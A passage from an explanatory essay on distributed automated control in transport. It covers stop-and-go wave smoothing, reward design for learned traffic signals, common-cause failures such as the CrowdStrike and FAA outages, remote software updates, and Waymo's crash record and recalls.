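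The experiment counts both for and against the first premise. Testing one such car on an empty road would not have revealed the problem. But Gunter and colleagues took their formula from tests with two cars and used it to simulate the whole line. The simulation gave a dip of 21 mph at the back, reasonably close to the 25 mph in the real test. Engineers can therefore sometimes predict joint behaviour from individual behaviour if they measure how each controller responds to its neighbours. This is much easier for eight cars in one lane than for a city, where the controllers differ and their makers may keep the software secret.

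These waves can also form without automation, as one did among Sugiyama's drivers. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial cruise control may still be better than human drivers in this respect, but they did not compare the two.

### A few cars can calm a road

The same interaction can also smooth traffic. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring and controlled the speed of one. They told the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody else would smooth the traffic.

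In the most successful run, the controlled car tried to hold a steady speed close to the average of the traffic, and slowed only when it came too near the car in front. This let it keep up with the traffic overall, while the gap in front of it widened and narrowed, absorbing the wave before it reached the cars behind. At a target of 7.5 metres per second, the variation in speed fell by 80.8% and fuel use by 42.5% from their levels during the wave, and hard braking almost disappeared. When the researchers raised the target to 8 metres per second, the car kept catching up with the traffic and had to brake, and the wave returned. It also returned after they switched the controller off.

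None of this required learned AI. The controller followed a short set of rules. In a second run, a trained human driver holding a steady speed reduced fuel use by 22.1%. In a third, a controller that calculated the target speed itself reduced fuel use by 28.1%.

The results are more convincing on smoothness than on the number of cars a road can carry. Traffic flow rose by 14.1% in the best interval, but that interval lasted only 55 seconds, and flow was higher still after the researchers switched the controller off. In the third run, flow fell by 2.5%. Rings also differ from motorways. Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) point out that drivers on a ring of this size must stay below about 12 metres per second, or 27 mph, to be comfortable in the bend. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, add that the rings had about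 seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real roads.

The test on a real road took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe how more than 150 trained drivers took turns driving 100 cars through the morning rush hour. A central planner combined commercial traffic data, about three minutes old, with reports that the cars sent every second, and gave each car a target speed. A controller in each car then adjusted the car's acceleration or cruise-control setting to suit the traffic directly ahead. Along about four miles of the road, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle, including those outside the experiment.

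The drivers had the controllers switched on 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% the next day. On the 16th, two cars with their controllers on visibly weakened a wave. It grew again as four cars with theirs off passed through it, and then several active cars weakened it once more. A large patch of wasteful driving that day coincided with a group of inactive cars, and no patch that large appeared the next day. The controllers did not remove every wave, but the researchers had not expected them to with so few on the road. The comparison suggests that the controllers helped, but it covers only two days, and traffic may have differed between them for other reasons.

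*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a narrower test from the same experiment, in which a single car in one of the four lanes reduced the variation in speed. A central planner may therefore be useful but not essential.

Savings on real roads are likely to be smaller than on the ring. Ji and colleagues list earlier work in which learned controllers cut carbon dioxide by 35% in simulation but by 12–16% in field data. Using nine weeks of traffic measurements from Interstate 24, they also estimated that smoothing would cut passenger cars' carbon dioxide emissions by 9.8–14.1%, depending on the lane, if it added no more than a tenth of a mile to the gap in front of any car. Larger gaps would absorb more of each wave, but they also encourage other drivers to cut in or tailgate. The estimate holds each trip's duration fixed, so it does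 not show whether drivers would arrive sooner.

These experiments are the best evidence against pessimism about distributed control, because they show that controlling under 5% of the cars can improve how the rest are driven. But one team chose all the controllers and gave them the same goal. That would not be the case on a motorway full of cars from rival makers, each tuned for its own passengers' comfort.

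### Signals with incomplete rewards

A learned traffic signal is trained to maximise its reward, which designers often base on keeping its own queues short. Suppose junction A has 30 cars waiting on the main road and 15 on a cross street. The main road leads to junction B, where 40 cars are already waiting and the signal lets 15 through every minute. In the next minute, A can release either 20 cars from the main road, which all join the queue at B, or 10 cars from the cross street, which leave the area. Ignoring any other arrivals, the queues a minute later are as follows.

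| Choice at junction A | Cars waiting at A | Cars waiting at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the main road | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Release the cross street | 35 | 25 | 60 |

Releasing the main road gives A the better score but leaves ten more cars waiting in the network. If A keeps doing it, the queue at B may eventually stretch back to A and block the cross street. A's own count doesn't reflect the problem until then. A program that plans far enough ahead might learn to hold traffic back. But if the queue blocks some other street first, A's reward never includes the delay there, however long the program trains.

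A better reward fixes this example. For each direction, the reward is the queue that the cars would leave minus the queue that they would join, multiplied by the number of cars released. Engineers call this pressure. The main road then scores (30 − 40) × 20 = −200 and the cross street (15 − 0) × 10 = 150, so A serves the cross street. In 2013 Pravin Varaiya proved that if every signal follows the pressure rule, queues stay bounded whenever any timing plan could keep them bounded. This is an exception to the first premise, because the rule needs only local counts but its guarantee covers the whole network. However, the proof assumes that every street has unlimited room for waiting cars, and a short city street may hold only twenty.

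The pressure rule still ignores anything the detectors don't count. A reward based on vehicles gives a bus with 50 passengers the same weight as a car with one, and may give pedestrians none. It can also leave a single car waiting on a side street indefinitely, because stopping a busy main road for it never increases the reward. Engineers usually handle these cases by adding fixed limits, such as a maximum wait.

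### Signals that learn side by side

Control becomes harder still when the programs that run neighbouring signals learn at the same time. Mussi and colleagues describe the standard mathematical model, a Markov game, in which the system's next state and each program's reward depend on the actions of all the programs. What one program learns about its own actions therefore holds only while the others behave as they did during the learning.

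Suppose controller A has learned that sending 20 cars to controller B causes little delay, because B clears them within two minutes. B then learns that it can shorten its own queues by giving more green time to a busy cross street. Cars from A now wait much longer, so A's estimate is wrong, even though its streets, detectors and reward are unchanged. A adapts by sending smaller groups. This shortens B's queue from A's direction, so B shifts more green time to the cross street and A's estimates are out of date again, a problem researchers call a moving target.

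The two signals may eventually settle down, but not necessarily on a good solution. Mussi and colleagues describe the general theoretical goal of such games as a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The 80-minute commute in Braess's paradox is also a Nash equilibrium, even though it is a poor outcome.

One remedy is to train all the signals together in a simulator, with a shared reward for the whole network, and stop the learning before installation. No signal then has to adapt to changes in how the others behave, at least until somebody retrains one. But a shared reward makes each signal's contribution hard to detect. If one good decision saves five minutes of waiting in a city where total waiting varies by thousands of minutes from hour to hour, the program needs a great many trials to learn that the decision was good.

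Learned controllers already work side by side on at least one real road. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) are about a group of them that sets speed limits on Interstate 24, the road of the 100-car test. This is an easier case than a city's signals, because one public agency runs the whole system and can give every controller the same goal. Mussi and colleagues also limit their work to programs that cooperate. At a junction where a city runs the signals and a company runs the navigation app, nobody can set a common reward for both.

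### When two autonomous ships meet

At sea, just two controllers can get into trouble even if both follow the collision regulations. A ship approaching another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (112.5 degrees from the bow) is overtaking and must keep clear. If it approaches from further forward on the starboard side, the ships are crossing, and the other ship must keep clear instead.

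Suppose an autonomous ship comes up on another's starboard side, at an angle very close to this boundary. Its software estimates the angle at 112 degrees, classifies the encounter as a crossing, and holds course. The other ship's software estimates 113 degrees, classifies the first ship as overtaking, and also holds course. Each decision would be right if the measurement behind it were right. After some minutes, each ship may detect that the other is not keeping clear and begin to manoeuvre, possibly at the same time and toward each other.

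The regulations address part of the problem by requiring a ship to assume it is overtaking if there is any doubt. A human officer near the boundary would probably feel some doubt, but software will treat a measurement of 112 degrees as exact unless its designer includes a margin for error. With a margin, the approaching ship gives way in doubtful cases, but the ship ahead may give way too, so margins reduce the danger without quite removing it.

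Few ships sail under autonomous control, so research on such encounters relies mainly on simulators. A maker that tests its software only against other copies of that software may miss the conflict, because the copies share the same margins. The direct solution is for the ships to exchange their planned manoeuvres by radio early enough to correct a disagreement, as officers sometimes do by voice. A maker can build a transmitter for this into its own ships, but it will help only if the other ship's maker has adopted the same message format.

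## Why faults reach many machines at once

Copies of one maker's ship software share the same faults as well as the same margins for error. According to the second premise, this lets a single error or outage reach many machines at once. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, calls the failure of several components from the same root cause a common-cause failure. This differs from a cascade, in which one failure triggers the next.

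If a heatwave shuts down the signal cabinets at forty junctions, that is a common-cause failure. If one cabinet fails and the queue at its junction blocks the next junction, and then the one after that, that is a cascade. Police can stop the cascade by keeping the second junction clear, but the city needs better cabinets to withstand the heat.

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) traces common-cause failures in digital control systems to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that connects the components that fail. Identical software provides a shared cause, but the copies fail together only if something triggers the fault in all of them at once. The 4,488 cars in Waymo's recall presumably all had the fault that made one of them roll past a hidden police officer, but they did not all encounter that situation at the same time. An update,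 a lost signal or a power cut can reach a whole fleet at once, as a blackout in San Francisco did in December 2025.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose a city has 1,000 signal controllers, and each fails on a given day with probability 1 in 1,000. On average, one controller fails a day. If the failures are independent, ten or more will fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of each controller's failure probability comes from a cause that all of them share. That cause has a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 a day, so all 1,000 controllers fail together once in 20,000 days (about 55 years) on average. Separate failures average 0.95 controllers a day, and the shared cause adds 1,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.05, so the overall average is still one a day.

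The average hides the danger because it gives 1,000 failures on one day in 20,000 the same weight as one failure every 20 days. A repair crew that can fix five controllers a day will rarely have a backlog when failures are independent, but after the shared failure it needs 200 days to repair all 1,000, not counting new faults. Past records may not reveal the danger either, because there is an 83% chance that ten years will pass without a shared failure. An engineer who sees 0.95 failures a day over that time will probably conclude that the controllers are slightly better than promised.

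Shared causes also make backups less useful than they seem. If a junction has two controllers that fail independently, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 19,600 days, or roughly 50 times as often. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has found that a higher potential for common-cause failure often adds substantially to the risk from a safety shortcoming.

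The 5% is invented, and the real share is hard to know. The NRC maintains a database of common-cause failures at nuclear plants, which helps analysts estimate the share there. Driverless cars and learned traffic signals have had much less time to build up such a record.

### One faulty file

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world. Files of this kind list the suspicious patterns that its security program looks for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the template for the file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In earlier files the last field accepted anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The new file required a specific match there, and the program read past the end of its list. Because the program runs deep inside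 the operating system, this error crashed Windows. The software that checked files before release had passed this one because it was also written to expect 21 values.

The mismatch had been present since February, but four earlier files had worked normally. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program itself in stages, but it sent these files to everyone at once. It released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

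That was long enough to affect 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. American Airlines, United and Delta asked for all their flights to stay on the ground, Good Morning America (2024) reported. SupplyChainBrain's *Worldwide Transportation Chaos After Widespread Software Crash* (2024) lists other effects on transport:

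- At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, the outage delayed or cancelled every flight.
- Two container terminals in Rotterdam could not load or unload ships.
- Port Houston's lorry gates were out of action for about three and a half hours, although ships continued to move.
- The freight railway Union Pacific had disruption of varying severity across its network and returned to full operation that afternoon.

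According to Railway Technology, the trouble on Britain's railways seems to have been mainly with ticket machines. These failures were in the office computers that support transport, and none of the reports describes a signal or interlocking giving a dangerous command.

Repairs took much longer than 78 minutes, because a computer that kept crashing was often unable to download the corrected file. United's staff had to restore more than 26,000 computers and other devices one at a time across 365 airports, according to Reason Foundation's *Airlines should learn from CrowdStrike outage*. At Delta, the common-cause failure set off a cascade when it overwhelmed the airline's crew-tracking software, and operations did not return to normal until 25 July. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and expected to lose $380 million in revenue, Fortune (2024) reported. Southwest and Alaska Airlines, which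 did not use CrowdStrike, had few cancellations, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2024). Across all customers, about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online by 29 July.

CrowdStrike sells AI-based protection, but it describes the faulty file as configuration data, separate from its AI models. The incident therefore provides strong evidence about shared software but little about machine learning. A November 2025 failure at the internet company Cloudflare was somewhat more closely connected to machine learning, because it involved a file listing the inputs for a model that distinguishes bots from people. The file unexpectedly doubled in size and spread through the company's network, taking down services from ChatGPT to the app of New Jersey's transit authority, as The Week's *Blackouts* recounts. The crash came from a program that could not handle a file of that size,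 not from the model's judgement.

Thapa and colleagues expect AI to create more of these hidden connections, because organisations with nothing else in common may depend on the same model, data or update channel. A map of tracks and cables would not show that two railways use the same dispatching model. Employers who screen applicants with the same model are connected in a similar way, though its errors don't stop any machines.

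### A shared signal at sea

Machines from different makers can fail together if they rely on the same signal. Most ships find their position with GPS or a similar satellite system. Jamming blocks the signal, while spoofing makes the receiver report a false position.

On 28 February 2026, the day American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships, according to the shipping intelligence company Windward (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Another company, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted 1,735 disruptions to 655 vessels by 3 March, most lasting three to four hours. A third company, cited in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*, counted at least 1,000 affected ships. By any of these counts, hundreds of ships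 lost reliable positions within a few days.

A witness told the UK Parliament that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). This figure needs caution because the ships can't all have been passing through the strait. Only about 21 a day completed the passage in the thirty days to early July, judging by tracking data in the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, a British office that monitors threats to shipping. The witness may have been counting ships in the wider Gulf. He may also have had the wrong year, since Windward published the same figure for June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran.

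Interference can also mislead a ship whose own receiver works. Ships broadcast their positions to one another to avoid collisions, so one ship's false position appears on its neighbours' screens. Radar partly solves this because it measures the distance and direction of nearby ships without satellites. An officer with radar and a clear view can still handle an ordinary crossing. The National reports that Britain's maritime agency has advised shipping companies and ports to plan how to operate without GPS, and that crews will have to refresh their chart skills. A crewless ship would need another built-in way to find its position.

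The evidence that interference causes accidents is weaker than the evidence that it causes disruption. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and analysts who had seen its reported position jump suspected interference. The following month, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz at a time of heavy jamming. In a preliminary account, the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Interference may have contributed to that misjudgement, since an officer with a false position is more likely to make one.

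### The American outages of November 2026

Several failures in the same week can have separate causes, even when they look like a common-cause failure. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. According to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage.

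Not everyone accepted this. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who said that if it was all a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. How surprising the cluster is depends on how often such outages normally happen. If newsworthy outages occur independently at an average of one a week, seven would occur in the same week about once every 230 years. At an average of two a week, this would happen about every four years. The count also tends to grow once the public is paying attention, because national news then covers problems it would be unlikely to report in a quiet week, such as sign-in trouble at a hotel chain.

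AI may indirectly connect some of the outages. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this work had kept some NSA systems from restarting. The rush could therefore be a shared cause, but it doesn't fit the explanations from Microsoft or the FAA.

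The FAA's outage cascaded from one router at a site in Arkansas. According to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, a technician had tried and failed to install the router in October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line, and forced the installation through. The router then began flooding the network with messages, making about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. This overloaded older equipment and made the network unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. At times, it affected both the primary and the backup lines.

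The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and controllers brought them down safely with the radios and radar that still worked. TPR's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the maker of an AI tool the FAA had begun to introduce said its product had played no part.

Technicians had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without trouble, but that record is compatible with a failure rate of about 4%, and the FAA plans more than 3,600 of these conversions. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a similar router outage had occurred in 2009 and that he did not think the safeguards introduced afterwards had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. The findings are still preliminary.

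### Repairs spread too

One argument for shared software is that it spreads repairs as quickly as faults. After the grounding, technicians switched off a suspect function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. When CrowdStrike withdrew its file, it protected every machine that had not yet connected. If a fault appears in one driverless car, the maker can correct the whole fleet before another car meets the same situation.

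The reply is convincing for faults that show up in one machine at a time, because the first failure warns the maker. It is much weaker when the trigger affects every machine at once, or when the failure also prevents the machines from receiving a repair, as it did on the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed.

Buying from several makers limits the damage in those cases. Suppose the city with 1,000 controllers buys five unrelated products, 200 of each, and each product has its own shared fault that strikes once in 20,000 days. Some group of 200 will then fail together about every 11 years, instead of all 1,000 every 55 years. The average number of controller failures is the same, but engineers have five products to maintain, and the products may be incompatible. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the FAA's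 contractor, L3Harris, blamed the November flood on an incompatibility between two types of router. A city that could cope with 200 dark junctions but not with 1,000 should probably still choose the five products, provided that it tests them together.

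## Remote updates and testing a system that keeps changing

If five makers' controllers are tested and one maker updates its software the following week, part of the result is out of date, and it may be hard to tell which part. The third premise is that distributed AI keeps changing in this way after its owner or a regulator has approved it. This is largely true of driverless cars, whose makers update the software several times a year. It is mostly false of railway signalling, where approved software can stay the same for years, but railways have the opposite problem of running equipment with flaws they already know about.

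### From build to rollback

A remote update is a change to installed software that its maker or operator sends over a network. A careful maker takes each update through seven steps.

1. Build: engineers change the code, model or settings and combine everything into one numbered version, so that they can later tell which machines run it.
2. Testing: they replay recorded situations, simulate new ones, and then try the version in a few vehicles with trained drivers at the wheel.
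3. Signing: the maker attaches a cryptographic signature. Each machine checks it to confirm that the file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since.
4. Staged rollout: the maker sends the version to a few machines first, and to the rest only if those behave well.
5. Installation: the machine waits until it is idle and has enough power. Many designs write the new version beside the old one instead of over it.
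6. Monitoring: the maker compares machines on the new version with machines on the old one, using frequent events such as hard braking or requests for help.
7. Rollback: if the comparison looks bad, the machines return to the old version.

A signature proves where a file came from, but not that it is free of faults. CrowdStrike's faulty file of July 2024 was a genuine CrowdStrike file. Rollback restores the old version's faults, including any security hole that the update closed, and it works only on machines that can still start and receive a command.

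Staged rollout works well for some faults and badly for others. Suppose a fleet of 4,000 cars drives 4 million miles a week, and the maker tries a new version on part of the fleet for one week. The table gives the chance that a fault in the new version will appear at least once.

| How often the fault appears | 1% of the fleet | 10% of the fleet | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 miles | 33% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
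| Once in 1 million miles | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| Once in 10 million miles | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |

A maker that waits a week at 1% of its cars and another week at 10% will almost certainly catch the most frequent of these faults and miss the rarest. The calculations also depend on the first cars driving in the same conditions as the rest. A version first released in July will meet hardly any school buses, and one first released in Phoenix in a dry month will meet no floods.

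### What an update changes

A security patch closes a hole that an intruder could use and should not change the machine's normal behaviour, so testers mainly check for unintended changes. They usually have to work quickly, because the risk of an attack grows once other people know about the hole.

When fixed logic changes, engineers can compare the old and new rules line by line. For a railway interlocking, they can also rerun the safety proof on the new rules.

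A retrained model can't be compared with the old one this way, because retraining may change millions of numbers at once. Suppose the old model fails in 100 of 10,000 test situations and the new one fails in 80. There are 20% fewer failures, but the new model may have fixed 70 of the old ones and introduced 50 new ones. Passengers who encounter one of those 50 situations every day would then be worse off.

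Changing a machine's map or settings can alter its behaviour as much as new code can, and it is often the fastest remedy available. When one of Waymo's robotaxis drove into floodwater in April 2026, the company changed the maps and weather limits for its whole fleet the same day. Software to make the cars handle floods better was still in development weeks later.

### How much driving shows that a harm is rare

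Engineers can usually check that they have fixed a common fault by trying to reproduce it. For rare harms they have to count miles. If the probability of a death is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e to the power −pn. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n miles without a death, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

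3/n

The 300 million failure-free hours that engineers would need to observe at a railway interlocking come from the same rule.

About 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2024. A driverless fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated 275 million in 2016, using the slightly lower death rate of the time. Showing that the cars are five times as safe would take 1.25 billion miles without a death. After n miles, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate is 3/n if nobody has died and about 4.7/n if one person has, whoever was to blame. A single death therefore raises the distance needed to match the average to nearly 400 million miles. Waymo has already been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025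 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. The total reached 271.3 million by the end of June, so the fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would take 14 months to drive 250 million miles, which is longer than a software version usually lasts. The version Waymo released in August 2025 was in general use for about two months, when the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. It therefore drove roughly 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles could show only that the version's death rate was below 19 per 100 million miles, or about 16 times the national average.

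Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or between two and three a week at the current pace. If a new version doubled that rate, the company would probably know within about a month of installing it on every car. A 20% increase would probably take more than a year to distinguish from chance. Sienicki and Sienicki's inequality, in which changes arrive faster than anyone can assess them, therefore holds for deaths and for small increases in injuries, but not for large increases in injuries.

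### Waymo's crash record

By its own analysis, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes in those 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes instead of about 1,024. It had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about 3 instead of 58. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts for robotaxis doing more of their driving in the busier parts of each city.

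One adjustment in the analysis favours Waymo. The company assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human figure to account for them. This is reasonable, since Waymo has to report all of its own, and without the adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction also varies by type of crash, from 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at junctions to only 48% for those in which one vehicle ran into the back of another.

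IIHS, the US insurance industry's research institute, checked Waymo's record independently. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The study was published in July 2026 but uses data from 2021 to 2024, so it describes software that Waymo had replaced long before. It covers only Waymo because the other companies don't publish their mileage. IIHS considers the current reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

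Both analyses support the view that these cars have prevented many injuries. Neither provides much evidence about freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Waymo also says it has too little data to judge deaths separately. Crash counts leave out problems that don't lead to a crash. A CNN investigation, summarised by SFist, documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or obstructed emergency crews. Waymo replied, correctly, that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, but even a rare incident can delay an ambulance.

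### School buses

Under US law, a recall is a formal notice that vehicles have a safety defect, and the remedy may be a remote update. Three of Waymo's recalls began after a car made a mistake that a learner driver would recognize.

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the fault to two features that were each sensible on their own. An older feature made the cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, so it drove on to clear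 the way.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. There were no collisions, but police issued 12 citations. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known case to repair every car, even though it owns them all and can reach them by radio.

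Waymo considered the software fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its cars continued to pass school buses illegally, and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining cases in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, both after the repair. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. Austin's school district alone has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Investigators have not established whether the original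 fault remained or the later cases had another cause.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the same-day remedy, which kept the cars off fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Waymo had not yet developed a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing it.

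The temporary remedy depended on knowing about the flood beforehand. In May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before anyone had issued a flash-flood advisory, and several cars got stuck. A newspaper employee's robotaxi got stuck three times on one trip, once after entering the water at normal speed, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which no weather service can forecast, and got no answer. In November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several cars blocked traffic on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

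These may not all be the same fault. The recall concerns faster roads, but one of the Atlanta cars got stuck in a church car park. A car that stops before reaching floodwater does what the recall requires, but it may still block the street.

### Construction zones

In April 2026 Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, as with the school buses, the cars would have ranked two reasonable aims in the wrong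 order.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and sent out new software between 16 and 29 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight, and slow the car down if it might be inside one. Freeway service resumed from 25 June.

The behaviour returned in the autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which draws on the recall filings, counts eight cars that entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo restricted the cars' operating conditions on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November, and the company added further restrictions over the next two days. California's motor vehicle department then barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.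 Waymo described its new recall as one of the "standard steps" in refining its technology. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane cases, but was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

Waymo's record on updates is thus much weaker than its record on crashes. In all three cases it found the problem, told the regulator and changed the whole fleet within days or weeks, which no authority could do with human drivers. But each time, cars later did something very similar. An update fixes only the part of the problem that the engineers have understood.

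### Does old evidence count for a new version?

One view is that each version has to be tested afresh. Engineers at Google, led by D. Sculley, argued in 2015 that in a machine-learning system "changing anything changes everything", because the components depend on one another in undocumented ways. The school-bus fault fits this view. The feature for making way had not changed, and someone who reviewed only the new predictions might have found them more accurate than the old ones. But millions of miles of correct behaviour around buses had depended on the old predictions, which the update replaced.

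The opposite view is that most of the evidence from earlier versions carries over to a new one. A new version usually keeps the same sensors, brakes and maps and most of the same code, and the maker can test it on every difficult situation that earlier versions met. Waymo pools all its versions in its analysis and points out that researchers do the same with older technology, for instance when they study several makers' automatic emergency brakes together. Splitting the miles into smaller groups would also make the results less certain.

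Waymo's published totals provide a rough test of whether updates change safety. The company reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes in its analysis of 170 million miles, and the same figure at 220 million and 271 million. For the total to stay at 82%, the reduction over the last 51 million miles must have been about 80% to 85%. Waymo replaced its software several times over this period, so updates have probably not made the cars much better or worse at avoiding ordinary injury crashes.

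That is good evidence about how Waymo makes new versions, but weaker evidence about the next version. The 3/n rule works for versions as well as for miles. If a company has issued 20 versions and none has been disastrous, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one will be disastrous is about 3/20, or 15%, however many miles the 20 versions drove. This calculation treats the versions as independent draws from the same process, so it overstates the risk of a small correction and understates the risk of a complete redesign.

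Some statisticians would compromise by counting each old mile as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is one half, 200 million old miles count as 100 million new ones. The right fraction depends on how much the update has changed the car's behaviour, which is largely a matter of judgement before anyone has driven the new version.

The disagreement shrinks when each harm is considered separately. Common crashes have not visibly changed across many software versions, so it seems reasonable to apply most of the earlier evidence to a new version. For a rare situation that depends on how the software ranks two rules, such as a stopped school bus or a coned-off lane, very little of that evidence should count until someone has tested the situation again.

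### Who has to approve a change

UN Regulation 156, which the EU and Japan apply among others, deals directly with software updates to vehicles. A carmaker must first have an approved system for managing updates, and its certificate lasts at most three years. For each update the maker has to record:

- which vehicles the update is for, and whether it is compatible with their equipment;
- whether it affects anything that the authorities approved when they approved the type of vehicle;
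- whether it affects safety.

If the update does affect the approval, the maker must go back to the authority before sending it out. Software that is relevant to an approval carries an identification number that an inspector can read from the vehicle. The vehicle must have protection against forged updates, and if an installation fails, it must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

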